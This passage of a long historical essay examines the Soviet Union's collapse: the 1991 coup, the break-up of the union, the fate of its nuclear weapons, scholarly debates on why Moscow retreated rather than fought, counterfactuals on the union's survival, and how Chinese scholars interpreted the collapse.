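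In March 1991 Gorbachev held a referendum on keeping the union. Six republics boycotted it, and 78% of voters in the rest said yes. But the question described the union as a renewed federation of sovereign republics, which voters could interpret in different ways. In June Yeltsin won a popular election for the new post of president of Russia. Gorbachev had never risked a popular vote, and the Soviet legislature had made him president. He now negotiated a treaty that would have left the central government with little more than defence, foreign policy and some shared economic powers. Russia and two other republics planned to sign it on 20 August.

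### The August coup

The leaders of the coup held nearly every post that should have mattered. They included the heads of the KGB, the army and the police, the prime minister and the vice-president. In July the KGB had bugged a conversation in which Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the leader of Kazakhstan discussed dismissing several of them. On 18 August the plotters cut off the telephones at Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency or resign. By his own account, he refused. The next morning they announced that he was ill and sent tanks into Moscow.

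The plotters of the August 1991 coup had ordered 250,000 pairs of handcuffs but did not arrest Yeltsin, who reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building. The plotters planned an assault for the night of 20–21 August by paratroopers, police troops and Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit. Alpha's officers looked at the crowd, concluded that they would have to kill hundreds of people, and refused to go in. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, was in touch with Yeltsin's side and kept his men back. Three young men died that night when a crowd tried to block armoured vehicles in an underpass. In the morning Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov ordered the army out of Moscow.

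Those involved later disagreed about who had received a definite order to attack and who had refused it, and they all had an interest in which account was believed. But experience had given the officers good reason to hesitate. Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, in January 1991, and Gorbachev then denied ordering it. After the killings in Tbilisi in 1989, politicians had let the army take the blame. If the assault on the parliament failed, the officers could expect the same from the committee, whose members seemed unsure of themselves. They would also be attacking Yeltsin, who had just won an election.

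### The December agreement

The three-day coup hastened the break-up that its plotters had hoped to prevent. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia, and Gorbachev resigned as its leader. On 24 August the Ukrainian legislature, which still had a communist majority, voted almost unanimously for independence. Many of its members were eager to break with Moscow because Yeltsin was shutting down their party there. By the end of November the Soviet government needed Russian money to pay its own staff.

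On 1 December more than 90% of Ukrainian voters approved independence. A week later Yeltsin met the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus in the Belovezha forest. They declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, agreed to respect each other's borders and founded a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States. Eight more republics joined on 21 December. Gorbachev considered the agreement illegal but had no army or police force willing to stop it, and he resigned on 25 December.

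### The violence

The break-up was less peaceful than people in the West often remember. These are some of the worst incidents before December 1991, with commonly cited death tolls.

| Place and date | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sumgait, Azerbaijan, February 1988 | Mobs attacked Armenians | 32 (official) |
| Fergana Valley, Uzbekistan, June 1989 | Crowds attacked Meskhetian Turks | about 100 |
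| Baku, Azerbaijan, January 1990 | Soviet army took the city | over 130 |
| Osh, Kyrgyzstan, June 1990 | Kyrgyz and Uzbeks fought over land | several hundred |
| Vilnius, Lithuania, January 1991 | Soviet forces seized the television tower | 14 |

Gorbachev declared the state of emergency in Baku, so he was not always opposed to using force inside the country. Much worse violence followed the end of the Soviet state. The war between Armenians and Azerbaijanis over Nagorno-Karabakh killed perhaps 30,000 people by 1994, and a civil war in Tajikistan killed tens of thousands. Most of these conflicts were between neighbouring peoples or rival local factions, and no republic had to fight a major war against Moscow to leave the union.

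### One nuclear command

The Soviet Union had around 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1991. Most of the long-range ones were in Russia, but Ukraine had about 1,900, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus fewer than 100. Shorter-range weapons were more widely spread, and the army was already moving them back to Russia.

The coup plotters cut Gorbachev's link to the nuclear command system for about three days. The defence minister, one of the plotters, had a second set of the system's communications equipment, and the chief of the General Staff had a third. On 25 December Gorbachev's set went to Yeltsin. The new states agreed to keep the strategic forces under a single command, led by the last Soviet defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. Yeltsin promised not to order a launch without the agreement of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, but they had no physical means of stopping him.

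The launch codes were in Moscow, and the officers at the missile bases went on taking orders from there. A local commander had nothing to gain from a missile that he could not fire or easily sell. Western governments offered the new states recognition and aid and pressed them to give up the weapons. Ukraine held out longest, claiming ownership of the missiles on its soil. It agreed in 1994, in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The last warheads outside Russia left Belarus in November 1996.

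## Why decline led to retreat and not to war

Soviet leaders lost their allies and then their state while commanding one of the world's largest armies and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Copeland's theory of declining powers gave reason to fear that they would fight first. Scholars have debated since 1991 why the Soviet leaders retreated instead.

### Theories caught out

Brooks and Wohlforth quote the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, who wrote in 1999 that mainstream theory "simply had difficulty explaining the end of the Cold War". This difficulty helped to revive constructivism, a school of thought in which a state's interests depend partly on its leaders' ideas about what kind of state it is.

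Around 1991, many scholars judged Soviet power by its armed forces, which had hardly declined. Material weakness therefore seemed too small to explain such a large change of policy, and it looked easy to argue that ideas had caused it. According to Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, most of these scholars accepted by the mid-1990s that the decline had been serious. But they thought Soviet leaders could just as easily have muddled on or turned aggressive, and that something other than decline had made them choose retrenchment.

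### The economic case

In 2000 Brooks and Wohlforth argued that economic pressure explained most of that choice. They asked why Soviet leaders preferred retrenchment to continuing as before, and considered only the economic costs of continuing. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain's economy grew only 0.8 points a year slower than Germany's between 1893 and 1913, and that gap was enough to make Britain cut commitments and seek better relations with its rivals.

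The Soviet position was worse than Britain's had been. Britain had several rivals, which would use some of their new strength against each other, while the Soviet Union had one great rival, allied to most of the other rich economies. A leading power can also lose ground for years and still be first, as the United States did while other countries recovered from the Second World War. The Soviet Union was the challenger, and because its economy had never come close to the American economy in size, it had to keep gaining to keep competing.

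Copeland had drawn a more alarming conclusion from the same situation, that having a single great rival made a declining state more likely to attack. Both arguments are reasonable, because a bipolar order makes decline more urgent but doesn't determine how leaders respond.

The order of events fits the economic explanation fairly well. Politburo records from 1980 to 1984 are full of worried remarks about Soviet power. A KGB veteran recalled Yuri Andropov, then head of the agency, saying in 1980 that the country had used up its quota of interventions abroad. Gorbachev at first raised the military budget, escalated the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to clients in the developing world. He turned to large unilateral cuts only in 1988, after his economic acceleration programme had failed. When he announced a reduction of 500,000 troops that December, the Politburo discussed telling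 the public how much defence really cost. Gorbachev refused because people who knew the figure would think the cuts absurdly small.

If Gorbachev's new ideas had caused the retreat, officials who rejected those ideas should have read the situation differently. Many did not:

- **Dmitry Yazov**, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup, said in 1999 that the country absolutely had to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the power to oppose the whole of NATO.
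- **Sergei Akhromeev**, a former chief of the General Staff who killed himself when the coup failed, had written that the economic possibilities for military confrontation "had been exhausted".
- **Igor Belousov**, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, told colleagues discussing a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that he could accept a two-to-one disadvantage.
- **Oleg Baklanov**, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, did resist. He claimed that defence took less than 12% of output, where Gorbachev said 20%, but few people believed him. He later allowed that it might have been 15%.

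Officials like these fought particular concessions and defended their own budgets. In Brooks and Wohlforth's account, their objections never added up to another strategy.

### English's reply

In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, Robert English accused the two of favouring material explanations and neglecting the "new thinkers". These were the officials and academics around Gorbachev who wanted to end the rivalry with the West, not just make it cheaper.

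He agreed that the Soviet Union was the most overextended empire in modern history, and that economic decline was necessary for reform to begin. But in passages that Brooks and Wohlforth quote, he argued that most of the old leadership would have been content to muddle through indefinitely. Hardliners had obstructed arms control, and Gorbachev had needed considerable political skill to get past them. He thought Gorbachev had intended radical change from the start, for reasons of principle. He saw Yazov's later statements as those of a careerist who had gone along with his superior.

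He also offered an alternative that Soviet leaders might have chosen. General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, recalled that he and Marshal Ogarkov had wanted to stop supporting expensive client states in the developing world, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching American weapons one for one. Brooks and Wohlforth cited the same interview, in which Gareev said he had also wanted a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe, no more aircraft carriers, and three branches of the armed forces instead of five. They called this a hardliner's version of retrenchment that went further than anything Gorbachev achieved before 1988.

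They are right about that, but Gareev also wanted his crash programme in microelectronics. He proposed a leaner Soviet Union that could keep competing with the United States, whereas Gorbachev ended the competition. If both policies count as retrenchment, economic pressure can explain why Soviet leaders retrenched but not why the Cold War ended.

### What evidence would settle it

The two explanations lead to different expectations.

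| Question | If economic pressure decided | If ideas decided | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did hardliners see the economy? | Much as reformers did | Quite differently | Much as reformers did, but largely from later recollections |
| When did the big concessions come? | After acceleration failed | Soon after Gorbachev took office | Mostly from late 1987 |
| Did hardliners have another strategy? | No workable one | Yes, a developed one | None had come to light by 2002 |
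| How far did the concessions go? | As far as they saved or earned money | Further | Mixed |

The last row is mixed because some concessions brought in money. In 1990 West Germany promised about 15 billion marks in grants and credits in connection with the withdrawal of Soviet troops. But Soviet leaders who only wanted to save money could have cut subsidies to Eastern Europe without accepting the loss of every allied government there.

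Recollections are weak evidence on both sides. A hardliner speaking in 1999 might hide his opposition, as English suspected, or exaggerate it to look like a patriot. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest checking what an official believed before his appointment, what studies he ordered, and how he argued with colleagues. Yazov had military historians review every Russian military reform since the early sixteenth century, and he was most impressed by the troop cuts that followed defeat in the Crimean War. This suggests he meant what he said about money, although the story comes from a friend's biography of him. Documents from 1985 and 1986 would be better evidence. A private paper in which Gorbachev planned to give up control of Eastern Europe would support English's case, as would a serious General Staff plan for continuing the old policy.

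Brooks and Wohlforth say that they never thought retrenchment was inevitable, only that it was the most likely response. They also accept that ideas may explain more detailed decisions. Economic pressure could have made each step of the retreat likely even if the whole outcome was unlikely. As an invented example, suppose the pressure gave a 70% chance to each of four steps: cutting the armed forces, tolerating non-communist governments in Eastern Europe, accepting a united Germany in NATO, and keeping Soviet troops in barracks throughout. If the steps were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. In reality, each step probably made the next more likely.

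They also compared retrenchment with the old policy, not with war. Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 when they were short of oil.

### Why retreat was safe

Soviet leaders could retreat without fearing invasion. Germany had attacked through Poland in 1941, and Stalin wanted friendly governments in Eastern Europe partly as a barrier against another attack. By the 1980s the Soviet Union could destroy any invader with nuclear weapons, whoever governed Poland. Brooks and Wohlforth treat this as secondary. They argue that nuclear weapons could not have caused the new policy, because little about them had changed, but that they gave Soviet officials "a margin of safety" that made the policy easier to accept.

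Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), in *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, put more weight on this safety. In their view, Gorbachev was responding to two international conditions: both sides' vulnerability to nuclear attack and the character of the Western system. The West was a group of democracies whose voters mostly did not want a war, and the United States needed its allies' agreement, so the West was less likely than a conqueror to answer Soviet concessions by taking more by force.

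That looked less reassuring from Moscow in 1983. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, calls it the most dangerous year since the Cuban missile crisis. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union the focus of evil in the modern world, and two weeks later he announced his plan for missile defence. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in November new American missiles began to arrive in Europe.

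The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons had also kept it safe under Brezhnev, who kept adding to them. Safety made retreat possible, but someone had to see that it did and act on it. Deudney and Ikenberry accept this, and argue that Gorbachev recognised the opportunity because of an unusual mixture of liberal internationalism and progressive Marxism, and because he and Reagan had both come to see nuclear weapons differently from their own security establishments.

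### Gorbachev, Reagan and trust

Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons seems to have been sincere. Suri cites an adviser's recollection that Reagan visited the North American air defence headquarters in 1979 and was horrified to learn that the United States could not stop even one missile launched by accident. Reagan and Gorbachev declared at Geneva in November 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. At Reykjavik the next October they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Reagan would not restrict missile-defence testing to the laboratory.

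The Americans could not tell from friendly talks whether Gorbachev wanted peace or only a pause before resuming the rivalry. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that Gorbachev won their trust through costly signals, meaning concessions that a leader with hostile plans would be unlikely to make.

Suppose that American officials see a 20% chance that Gorbachev is sincere. They think a sincere leader has a 60% chance of withdrawing tank divisions from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return, and a scheming one only 5%. If he withdraws them, the chance that he is sincere becomes:

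(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

But an official who knows how short of money the Soviet Union is might think that a schemer would also have to make the cuts. If there is a 40% chance that a schemer would make them, the chance that the leader is sincere is only 27%. The stronger the economic reasons for a concession, the less it proves about the person making it. This may be one reason the Bush administration still doubted Gorbachev after his speech at the United Nations.

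Trust between Reagan and Gorbachev helps explain the 1987 missile treaty and the calmer relations that followed. It explains less about the events of 1989, because Reagan left office that January, before Poland's elections.

### Did American pressure win?

Some of Reagan's admirers give him most of the credit. The political scientist Henry Nau, whose view Deudney and Ikenberry summarise, argues that the American military build-up, missile defence, economic recovery and confidence in Western values pushed the Soviet Union into an untenable position. If so, Soviet concessions should have followed increases in pressure, perhaps after a delay.

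| Years | American pressure | Soviet policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | Sanctions over Afghanistan; military build-up | No invasion of Poland; limits on military spending |
| 1983 | Missile-defence plan; new missiles in Europe | Negotiators leave the arms talks |
| 1985–86 | Congress halts real growth in the military budget; summits begin | Return to talks; higher military spending; escalation in Afghanistan |
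| 1987 | Negotiation | Missile treaty |
| 1988–89 | Negotiation, then a long policy review | Unilateral troop cuts; acceptance of change in Eastern Europe |

The largest Soviet concessions came after American pressure had stopped growing. When it was rising fastest, Soviet leaders resisted it, and Gorbachev at first responded by spending more.

The missile treaty is the best evidence for Reagan's policy. In 1981 he proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders refused. Six years later they accepted a very similar deal and destroyed about 1,850 missiles, while the Americans destroyed about 850. The Soviets would have had little reason to agree if the Americans had never deployed missiles of their own. Akhromeev told Secretary of State Shultz that they had made "such a lopsided deal" because his country was in trouble.

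The evidence is mixed on whether the Soviets saw Reagan's missile defence plan as a real threat. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that the leadership did. Suri warned in 2002 that such claims rested on limited research. The Katayev papers suggest that Soviet experts were less alarmed, but Gorbachev still feared the cost of another round of the arms race.

Much of the pressure also began before Reagan took office. The United States and its allies had restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc since the late 1940s. These restrictions did more harm by the 1980s, and Brooks and Wohlforth find that Soviet officials knew they could get them loosened only by moderating their foreign policy. Gorbachev legalised foreign investment in 1987, and by the end of 1988 he was allowing foreigners to hold majority stakes in joint ventures. Every president since Truman deserves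 some credit for keeping up the pressure. Reagan deserves more for being willing, in his second term, to negotiate with a Soviet leader whom many of his supporters distrusted.

### Other declining powers

The Soviet retreat looks less strange when compared with how other powers handled decline. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compared eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870. Most of these powers retrenched, and they did markedly better than those that did not, according to *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center summary of the research. They typically shifted burdens to allies, cut military spending and stayed out of disputes. The faster a power declined, the more it retrenched. In a 2018 book that cut the list to sixteen cases, MacDonald and Parent explained this as a wish to stay solvent. A bankrupt state may lose its independence, as Defense One (2018)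 summarizes their argument.

MacDonald and Parent identified decline from changes in the great powers' relative output. In *Decline or Renewal?*, Zelikow (2019) agrees with their general conclusion but objects to this measure. Kyle Haynes had also objected to it in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012), an exchange of letters. By this measure, neither the United States nor China has ever declined, although Americans have worried about decline in almost every decade since the 1950s. Zelikow argues that leaders act on what they believe about their country's prospects, so studies should look for periods when leaders thought their country was declining. MacDonald and Parent answer that no other measure works equally well across countries and periods.

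China shows why the choice of cases matters. It fell further behind the United States during the famine of 1958–62, but it broke with Moscow and fought a war with India. After the Cultural Revolution weakened it again, it sought better relations with Washington. Zelikow believes that adding such cases would still leave plenty of examples of sensible retrenchment.

A more serious fault, for anyone worried about preventive war, is that the measure omits any state that expects to decline and attacks before its output falls behind. Germany in 1914 is missing for roughly this reason. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared Russia's growing power, and this affected how he handled the crisis that July, though he was not planning a preventive war. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia had recovered through the kind of retrenchment that MacDonald and Parent recommend.

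Most of the period since 1870 was also multipolar. Russia could settle its quarrel with Britain after 1905 and rely on France, but the Soviet Union had no comparable power to turn to. The record suggests that declining great powers normally retrench, but it is much weaker evidence about decline in a bipolar order, where Copeland thought the danger of war was greatest.

### What depended on Gorbachev

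Some retrenchment was likely under almost any leader who took office in 1985. Brezhnev's Politburo had already held back in Poland and tried to limit military spending, and Gareev's plan shows that even generals could favour large cuts. Nuclear weapons made an attack on the West close to suicidal and a Western invasion very unlikely, whoever was in charge. The men who seized power in August 1991 disliked the West and believed their state was dying, but they sent their tanks into Moscow and assured foreign governments that they would keep to Soviet treaties.

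The extent of the retreat depended much more on Gorbachev. Another leader could have cut the army, dropped distant allies and still helped Honecker to stay in power. Supporting Honecker would have been expensive and put Western credit at risk, but the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany when the Berlin Wall opened. Their commanders would probably have obeyed an order to restore control. Gorbachev did not give that order, even though he had no guarantee of getting anything in return.

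## Whether the Soviet Union could have survived without the reforms

By the time Gorbachev decided not to use force in 1989, four years of reform had weakened the economy and the Party. A leader who had never begun the reforms might not have faced that decision. Whether the Soviet Union would then have survived depends on who led it, what he did, how long it had to last, and what counts as the Soviet Union.

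In this section, survival means that the Communist Party still governs a state containing Russia and most of the other republics in 2000. The Soviet Union could have lost Poland, or even Estonia, and still survived in this sense. A democratic federation without Party rule would be a different kind of survival, and historians who disagree about whether the Soviet Union could have survived often mean different kinds.

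### What makes the question answerable

A what-if is easier to judge if it needs only a small change at the start. The Politburo chose Gorbachev in March 1985, and his possible rivals included Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old head of the Moscow Party organisation. In *Perestroika and the Five Transformations*, the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown argues that no other Politburo member would have followed remotely similar policies. The realistic alternatives would have used censorship, Party discipline and the security forces to keep change under control. A different leader would therefore have changed Soviet policy a great deal, but the economy, the army and the West would have started out the same.

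An alternative to the reforms is also more plausible if people at the time knew about it. Padgett (2010), in *The Politics of Communist Economic Reform*, recalls that Joseph Berliner set out four realistic options in 1983. Soviet leaders could make small adjustments, tighten discipline and central control, decentralise the whole economy, or keep planning heavy industry while allowing small private businesses around it. What happened to other communist governments with similar problems is also evidence of what might have happened in Moscow.

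### Carrying on as before

Suppose Grishin takes over and changes almost nothing. There is no investment drive, anti-alcohol campaign or enterprise law, and output per head grows by perhaps 1% a year.

The budget would have been manageable. According to Guriev, it was roughly in balance before 1985, and the fall in foreign trade earnings cost it about 2% of output. Grishin could have covered this by cutting investment from 29% of output to 27%. If the capital stock was worth three years of output, the cut would have slowed the growth of capital by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Even if capital is given its usual weight of 0.4 in calculating output growth, that growth would have fallen by less than 0.3 points.

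Hard currency was the tighter constraint. In May 1986 the CIA expected Soviet imports to fall in real terms to about their mid-1970s level, assuming oil at $18 a barrel, some new borrowing and large gold sales. How long the country could have avoided default depends on how much of the hard-currency shortfall its leader covered by borrowing. The Soviet Union owed the West about $29 billion at the end of 1985. This rough calculation uses an interest rate of 8% and a debt limit of $60 billion, about what the country owed when its credit ran out in 1990.

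| Borrowing each year, besides interest | Debt passes $60 billion in |
|---|---|
| $7 billion | 1989 |
| $3.5 billion | 1990 |
| Nothing | 1995 |
| Nothing, and exports also pay the interest | never |

Debt therefore limited how long the Soviet Union could last without reform only if its leader refused to cut imports. Grishin could have bought less Western machinery. He could also have diverted 20 million tonnes of oil a year from Eastern Europe to Western buyers, earning about $2.2 billion at $15 a barrel. Losing that oil would have put the allied governments at risk, so if stagnation had continued, Moscow would probably have lost its bloc, or fought a war to keep it, before the Party lost control of the Soviet Union itself.

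Miller (2014), in *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems*, calls it misleading to blame the collapse on oil. The calculation supports his claim up to about 1995. After that the claim is harder to support, because oil stayed cheap until about 2000 and the Siberian fields were becoming more expensive to work.

Grishin, who died in 1992, would also have been 86 in 2000. Each succession would have given a reformer another chance to take power. If each new leader had a 25% chance of starting political reform (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of the next two would do so would be 44%.

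### Andropov with better kidneys

Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB for fifteen years, became Soviet leader in November 1982 and died of kidney failure fifteen months later. He prosecuted corrupt officials, replaced many regional Party leaders, and sent police into shops, cinemas and bathhouses to catch people who should have been at work. Growth improved in 1983, though nobody can say how much of the improvement he caused.

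Discipline of this kind raises output only once. If people did 3% more work and labour has a weight of 0.6, output would rise by 1.8%, or about one year's growth. Discipline would not have given managers a reason to adopt new products or helped planners decide where to invest.

Its political effects might have lasted longer. By 1983 the KGB had broken up most dissident groups while holding perhaps a thousand political prisoners, compared with millions under Stalin. Repression took little force because few people thought resistance could succeed. The miners' strikes shook that belief only in 1989, after Gorbachev had spent four years showing that he was a different kind of leader, and Andropov would have given people less reason to test him.

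Andropov may also have planned to abolish the republics. His aide Arkady Volsky recalled years later that Andropov had asked him to design 41 territories to replace them. This would have removed the ready-made states that seceded in 1991, but it could also have set off the revolts it was meant to prevent. Young Kazakhs rioted in December 1986 merely because Moscow had sent a Russian to run their republic.

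Whether repression could work depended on when it came. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, written just after the August 1991 coup, suggests that the communist system might have survived if Gorbachev had joined the plotters, as Deng Xiaoping had sided with the hardliners in Beijing. His support would have helped them win over the generals. But by then the shops were empty, the republics were keeping the taxes they collected, and Russia had an elected president. Guriev thinks that more violence at that point could only have backfired. A crackdown in 1987 would have faced none of these obstacles.

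### Markets under Party rule

Many Russians believe that Gorbachev should have copied Deng, who freed markets while keeping the Party's monopoly on power. China freed its markets through a dual-track system, in which enterprises and farms delivered their planned quotas at state prices and sold anything extra at market prices.

Suppose a steelworks must deliver 100 tonnes to a tractor plant at 100 yuan a tonne, and the market price is 300. If it makes 110 tonnes, it can sell the extra ten for 3,000 yuan, and the tractor plant still gets its cheap steel. But the steelworks gets 200 yuan more for each quota tonne it secretly sells elsewhere. If nobody stops it, the tractor plant has to buy steel at 300 yuan, which it can afford only by cheating its own customers, and soon nobody delivers at state prices.

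Guriev concludes that dual-track reform works only if the government can enforce the quotas, and that the Soviet government was already too weak to enforce them because so many people had lost faith in the Party. That describes 1989 better than 1985. Factory directors still feared Party officials when Gorbachev took office, and he closed the Party's industrial departments himself in 1988. A similar reform would have had a better chance with those departments in place, though the same officials might have blocked it.

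There are other reasons to doubt that China's growth would have transferred:

- **Workers.** About 70% of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, compared with roughly 20% of Soviet workers in 1985. If 2% of the workforce left the land each year, China could continue for 35 years and the Soviet Union for ten.
- **Farm subsidies.** Soviet farm workers had guaranteed wages, and the state covered their farms' losses, so anyone who leased land gave up a secure income. Chinese peasants had much less to lose. Russia in Global Affairs' *My father thinks Gorbachev is an idiot* notes that China's leaders were receiving regular reports of near starvation in the late 1970s.
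- **Ministries.** Mao had thrown his own bureaucracy into chaos, while Gorbachev inherited officials who had been rising since Stalin's day. Guriev points out that Khrushchev had tried to move economic power to the regions, somewhat as China later did, and that officials rejected the reform and removed him in 1964.
- **Foreign capital.** When people ask the historian Stephen Kotkin why Gorbachev did not do what Deng did, he asks where the Soviet Hong Kong was. He told Jordan Schneider, in *Kotkin on China*, that investment and technology from Japan and Taiwan had reached China through Hong Kong, which had a market economy and British law.
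- **Expectations.** In 1989 output per head was 8% of the American level in China and 31% in the Soviet Union. Guriev argues that Soviet citizens compared themselves with the West and would not have been content with slow improvement.

Some of these obstacles were smaller than they look. Gorbachev replaced much of the old leadership within two years. The Party had also allowed private trade and farming in the 1920s while keeping full political control. Household plots took up about 3% of Soviet farmland but produced about a quarter of farm output, so a modest farm reform might have cut grain imports considerably. Small private businesses could also have filled gaps that state industry ignored. The Soviet Union probably could not have grown at Chinese rates, but it only needed enough food and consumer goods to keep people quiet while the Party stayed in charge.

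### Cohen: the system was being reformed

Most Western specialists concluded after 1991 that nobody could have reformed the Soviet system. The American historian Stephen Cohen, in *Was the Soviet System Reformable?* (2004), called this an assumption that few of them had tried to prove. He asked whether each of the system's main components had changed under Gorbachev, such as the official ideology, the Party's dictatorship, the state economy and the union of republics.

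Cohen found that all of them had. By 1990 the official ideology was close to Western social democracy. The Party had given up its legal monopoly, and an elected parliament was passing laws. Private cooperatives produced 5–6% of output. Cohen thought change was possible because the Soviet Union already had a constitution, elected councils and a federal structure on paper, so reformers only had to remove the controls that made these institutions meaningless.

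Cohen also thought the Party could have split into two electable parties. Gorbachev believed that 5 to 7 million of its 19 million members would follow him into a social democratic party. In 1990 surveys, 56% of citizens distrusted the Communist Party, but 81% distrusted the other parties. The conservatives won 40% of the vote in Russia's 1996 presidential election.

The leaders of nine republics had initialled a treaty to preserve the union when the August coup interrupted them. In Cohen's view, a few plotters stopped a reform that was succeeding. Gorbachev's own circle was less confident. In *Perestroika's Chance of Success*, Vadim Medvedev, a former member of Gorbachev's Politburo, put the chance of saving the union at perhaps one in ten.

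Five scholars answered Cohen in the same journal, in *Discussion of Stephen F. Cohen's "Was the Soviet System Reformable?"*. Brown replied that "reform" was too weak a word, because the communist system had ended by 1989–90, while the state lasted until December 1991. Mark Kramer welcomed Cohen's attack on the idea that the collapse was inevitable, but worried that Cohen implied the system could not have survived without drastic reform. Karen Dawisha thought Cohen had left out the system's most basic feature, the violence built into its institutions and absorbed by its people. Stephen Hanson looked for a position between inevitability and Cohen's belief that nearly anything was possible, and asked at what point reforming the system became replacing it.

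Brown's distinction is the strongest objection to Cohen's case. Cohen shows that the Soviet Union could change peacefully into something else, and that a smaller union might have outlived Party rule. But that is little evidence about whether the Party could have reformed and stayed in power. The treaty is also weaker evidence than he suggests, since republics that were already withholding taxes could have signed it and kept withholding them.

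### Kotkin: stable until someone opened it

Kotkin agrees that the collapse was not inevitable, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), he called the Soviet Union of 1985 "lethargically stable" (quoted in the Independent Institute's review). According to a book review in *Inquiries Journal*, he thought its elite could have kept it going for decades. In his view, it fell because Gorbachev tried to make it humane.

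Kotkin's reason, he told Schneider, is that a communist party that allows open debate will soon hear from people who want a different party. Its leaders must then crack down or give up their monopoly on power, because there is no stable position in between. Kotkin says the same thing began in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Soviet tanks ended both of those experiments, so nobody knows whether they would have become stable. Hungary's communists later allowed a good deal of private business and some open discussion for two decades without losing control. They kept their monopoly on power until 1989, but lost it soon after they let other parties form. Kotkin's rule seems sound for political competition, but less convincing as an argument against every loosening of control.

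### Cuba and North Korea

Kotkin also told Schneider that such regimes can fail at everything and still stay in power if they suppress every political alternative. The loss of Soviet trade and aid after 1991 tested this claim in Cuba and North Korea.

Cuban output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993, and imports by about three-quarters. Adults lost weight. After a crowd rioted in Havana in August 1994, Fidel Castro let people leave, and more than 30,000 set out on rafts. He legalised the dollar, farmers' markets and some self-employment, but did not legalise other political parties.

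North Korea suffered far more. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's output fell every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30% in all. The researchers Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that the mid-1990s famine killed 600,000 to a million people, or 3–5% of the population. Kim Il Sung, who had ruled since the state was founded, died in July 1994, and his son took over without any visible challenge.

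Soviet output per head, by contrast, was still rising in 1989. Both smaller regimes outlasted the Soviet Union by more than thirty years, so poor economic performance alone cannot be enough to bring down a communist government. Mongolia also supports this conclusion. It depended just as heavily on Moscow, but its leaders gave up their monopoly on power in 1990, before the worst of the economic shock, after protesters went on hunger strike and its Politburo chose not to use force.

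The survival of Cuba and North Korea is weaker evidence that the Soviet Union would have survived too. Neither was a federation of fifteen republics, each with a legislature that could become a real parliament. Both could present themselves as small nations under threat from the United States. China sent North Korea food and fuel, but no country was large enough to support the Soviet Union in the same way. Western banks would also have been slower to lend to Grishin than to Gorbachev.

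Their leaders were also prepared to let people go hungry. A Soviet leader who rationed food as Castro did, and was ready to shoot strikers, could probably have kept the Party in power until 2000. But Soviet leaders since Khrushchev had spent heavily on subsidies and imported grain because they feared having to do either.

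## What the Chinese Communist Party learned from the Soviet collapse, 1991–2026

China's leaders wanted to keep power, as Cuba's and North Korea's had, but also to make the country rich, and they have studied the Soviet collapse for more than thirty years to learn how. Zuo Fengrong, a historian at the Party's main training school, surveys this work in *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union*. Zuo explains that Chinese scholars use "the collapse" for three linked events: the break-up of the union, the Soviet party's loss of power and the failure of Soviet socialism. This definition leaves out the end of the rivalry with the United States.

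### Treachery or stagnation, 1991–2000

After the Tiananmen killings, Party hardliners blamed the troubles of socialism on "peaceful evolution", their name for a Western plan to turn socialist countries capitalist without a war. Deng Xiaoping used the idea himself in November 1989, when he spoke of a third world war without gunsmoke, as Sine recounts in *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*. But the hardliners also used it to attack his market reforms, which had let in Western money and ideas.

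Deng answered early in 1992 with a tour of the southern provinces. He said that reform's achievements had carried China through the crisis of 1989, that European socialism had failed because it left people poor and insecure, and that officials who lacked enthusiasm for reform should go. The *People's Daily* did not report the tour for about a month, a sign of his opponents' strength.

Chinese scholars then shifted their attention from Gorbachev to Brezhnev, as Li (2018) found in *The 1990s Chinese Debates Concerning the Causes for the Collapse*. One scholar likened the Soviet Union after the 1970s to a pool of stagnant water. Gao Fang, a historian of communism, wrote that "leftism" had dug the Soviet grave and that "rightism" had only put a nail in the coffin. In 1996 more than twenty members of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the main state research body, published a book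 of advice to Deng's successor, Jiang Zemin. They warned that a leader who avoided reform for the sake of stability, as Brezhnev had, would achieve neither reform nor stability.

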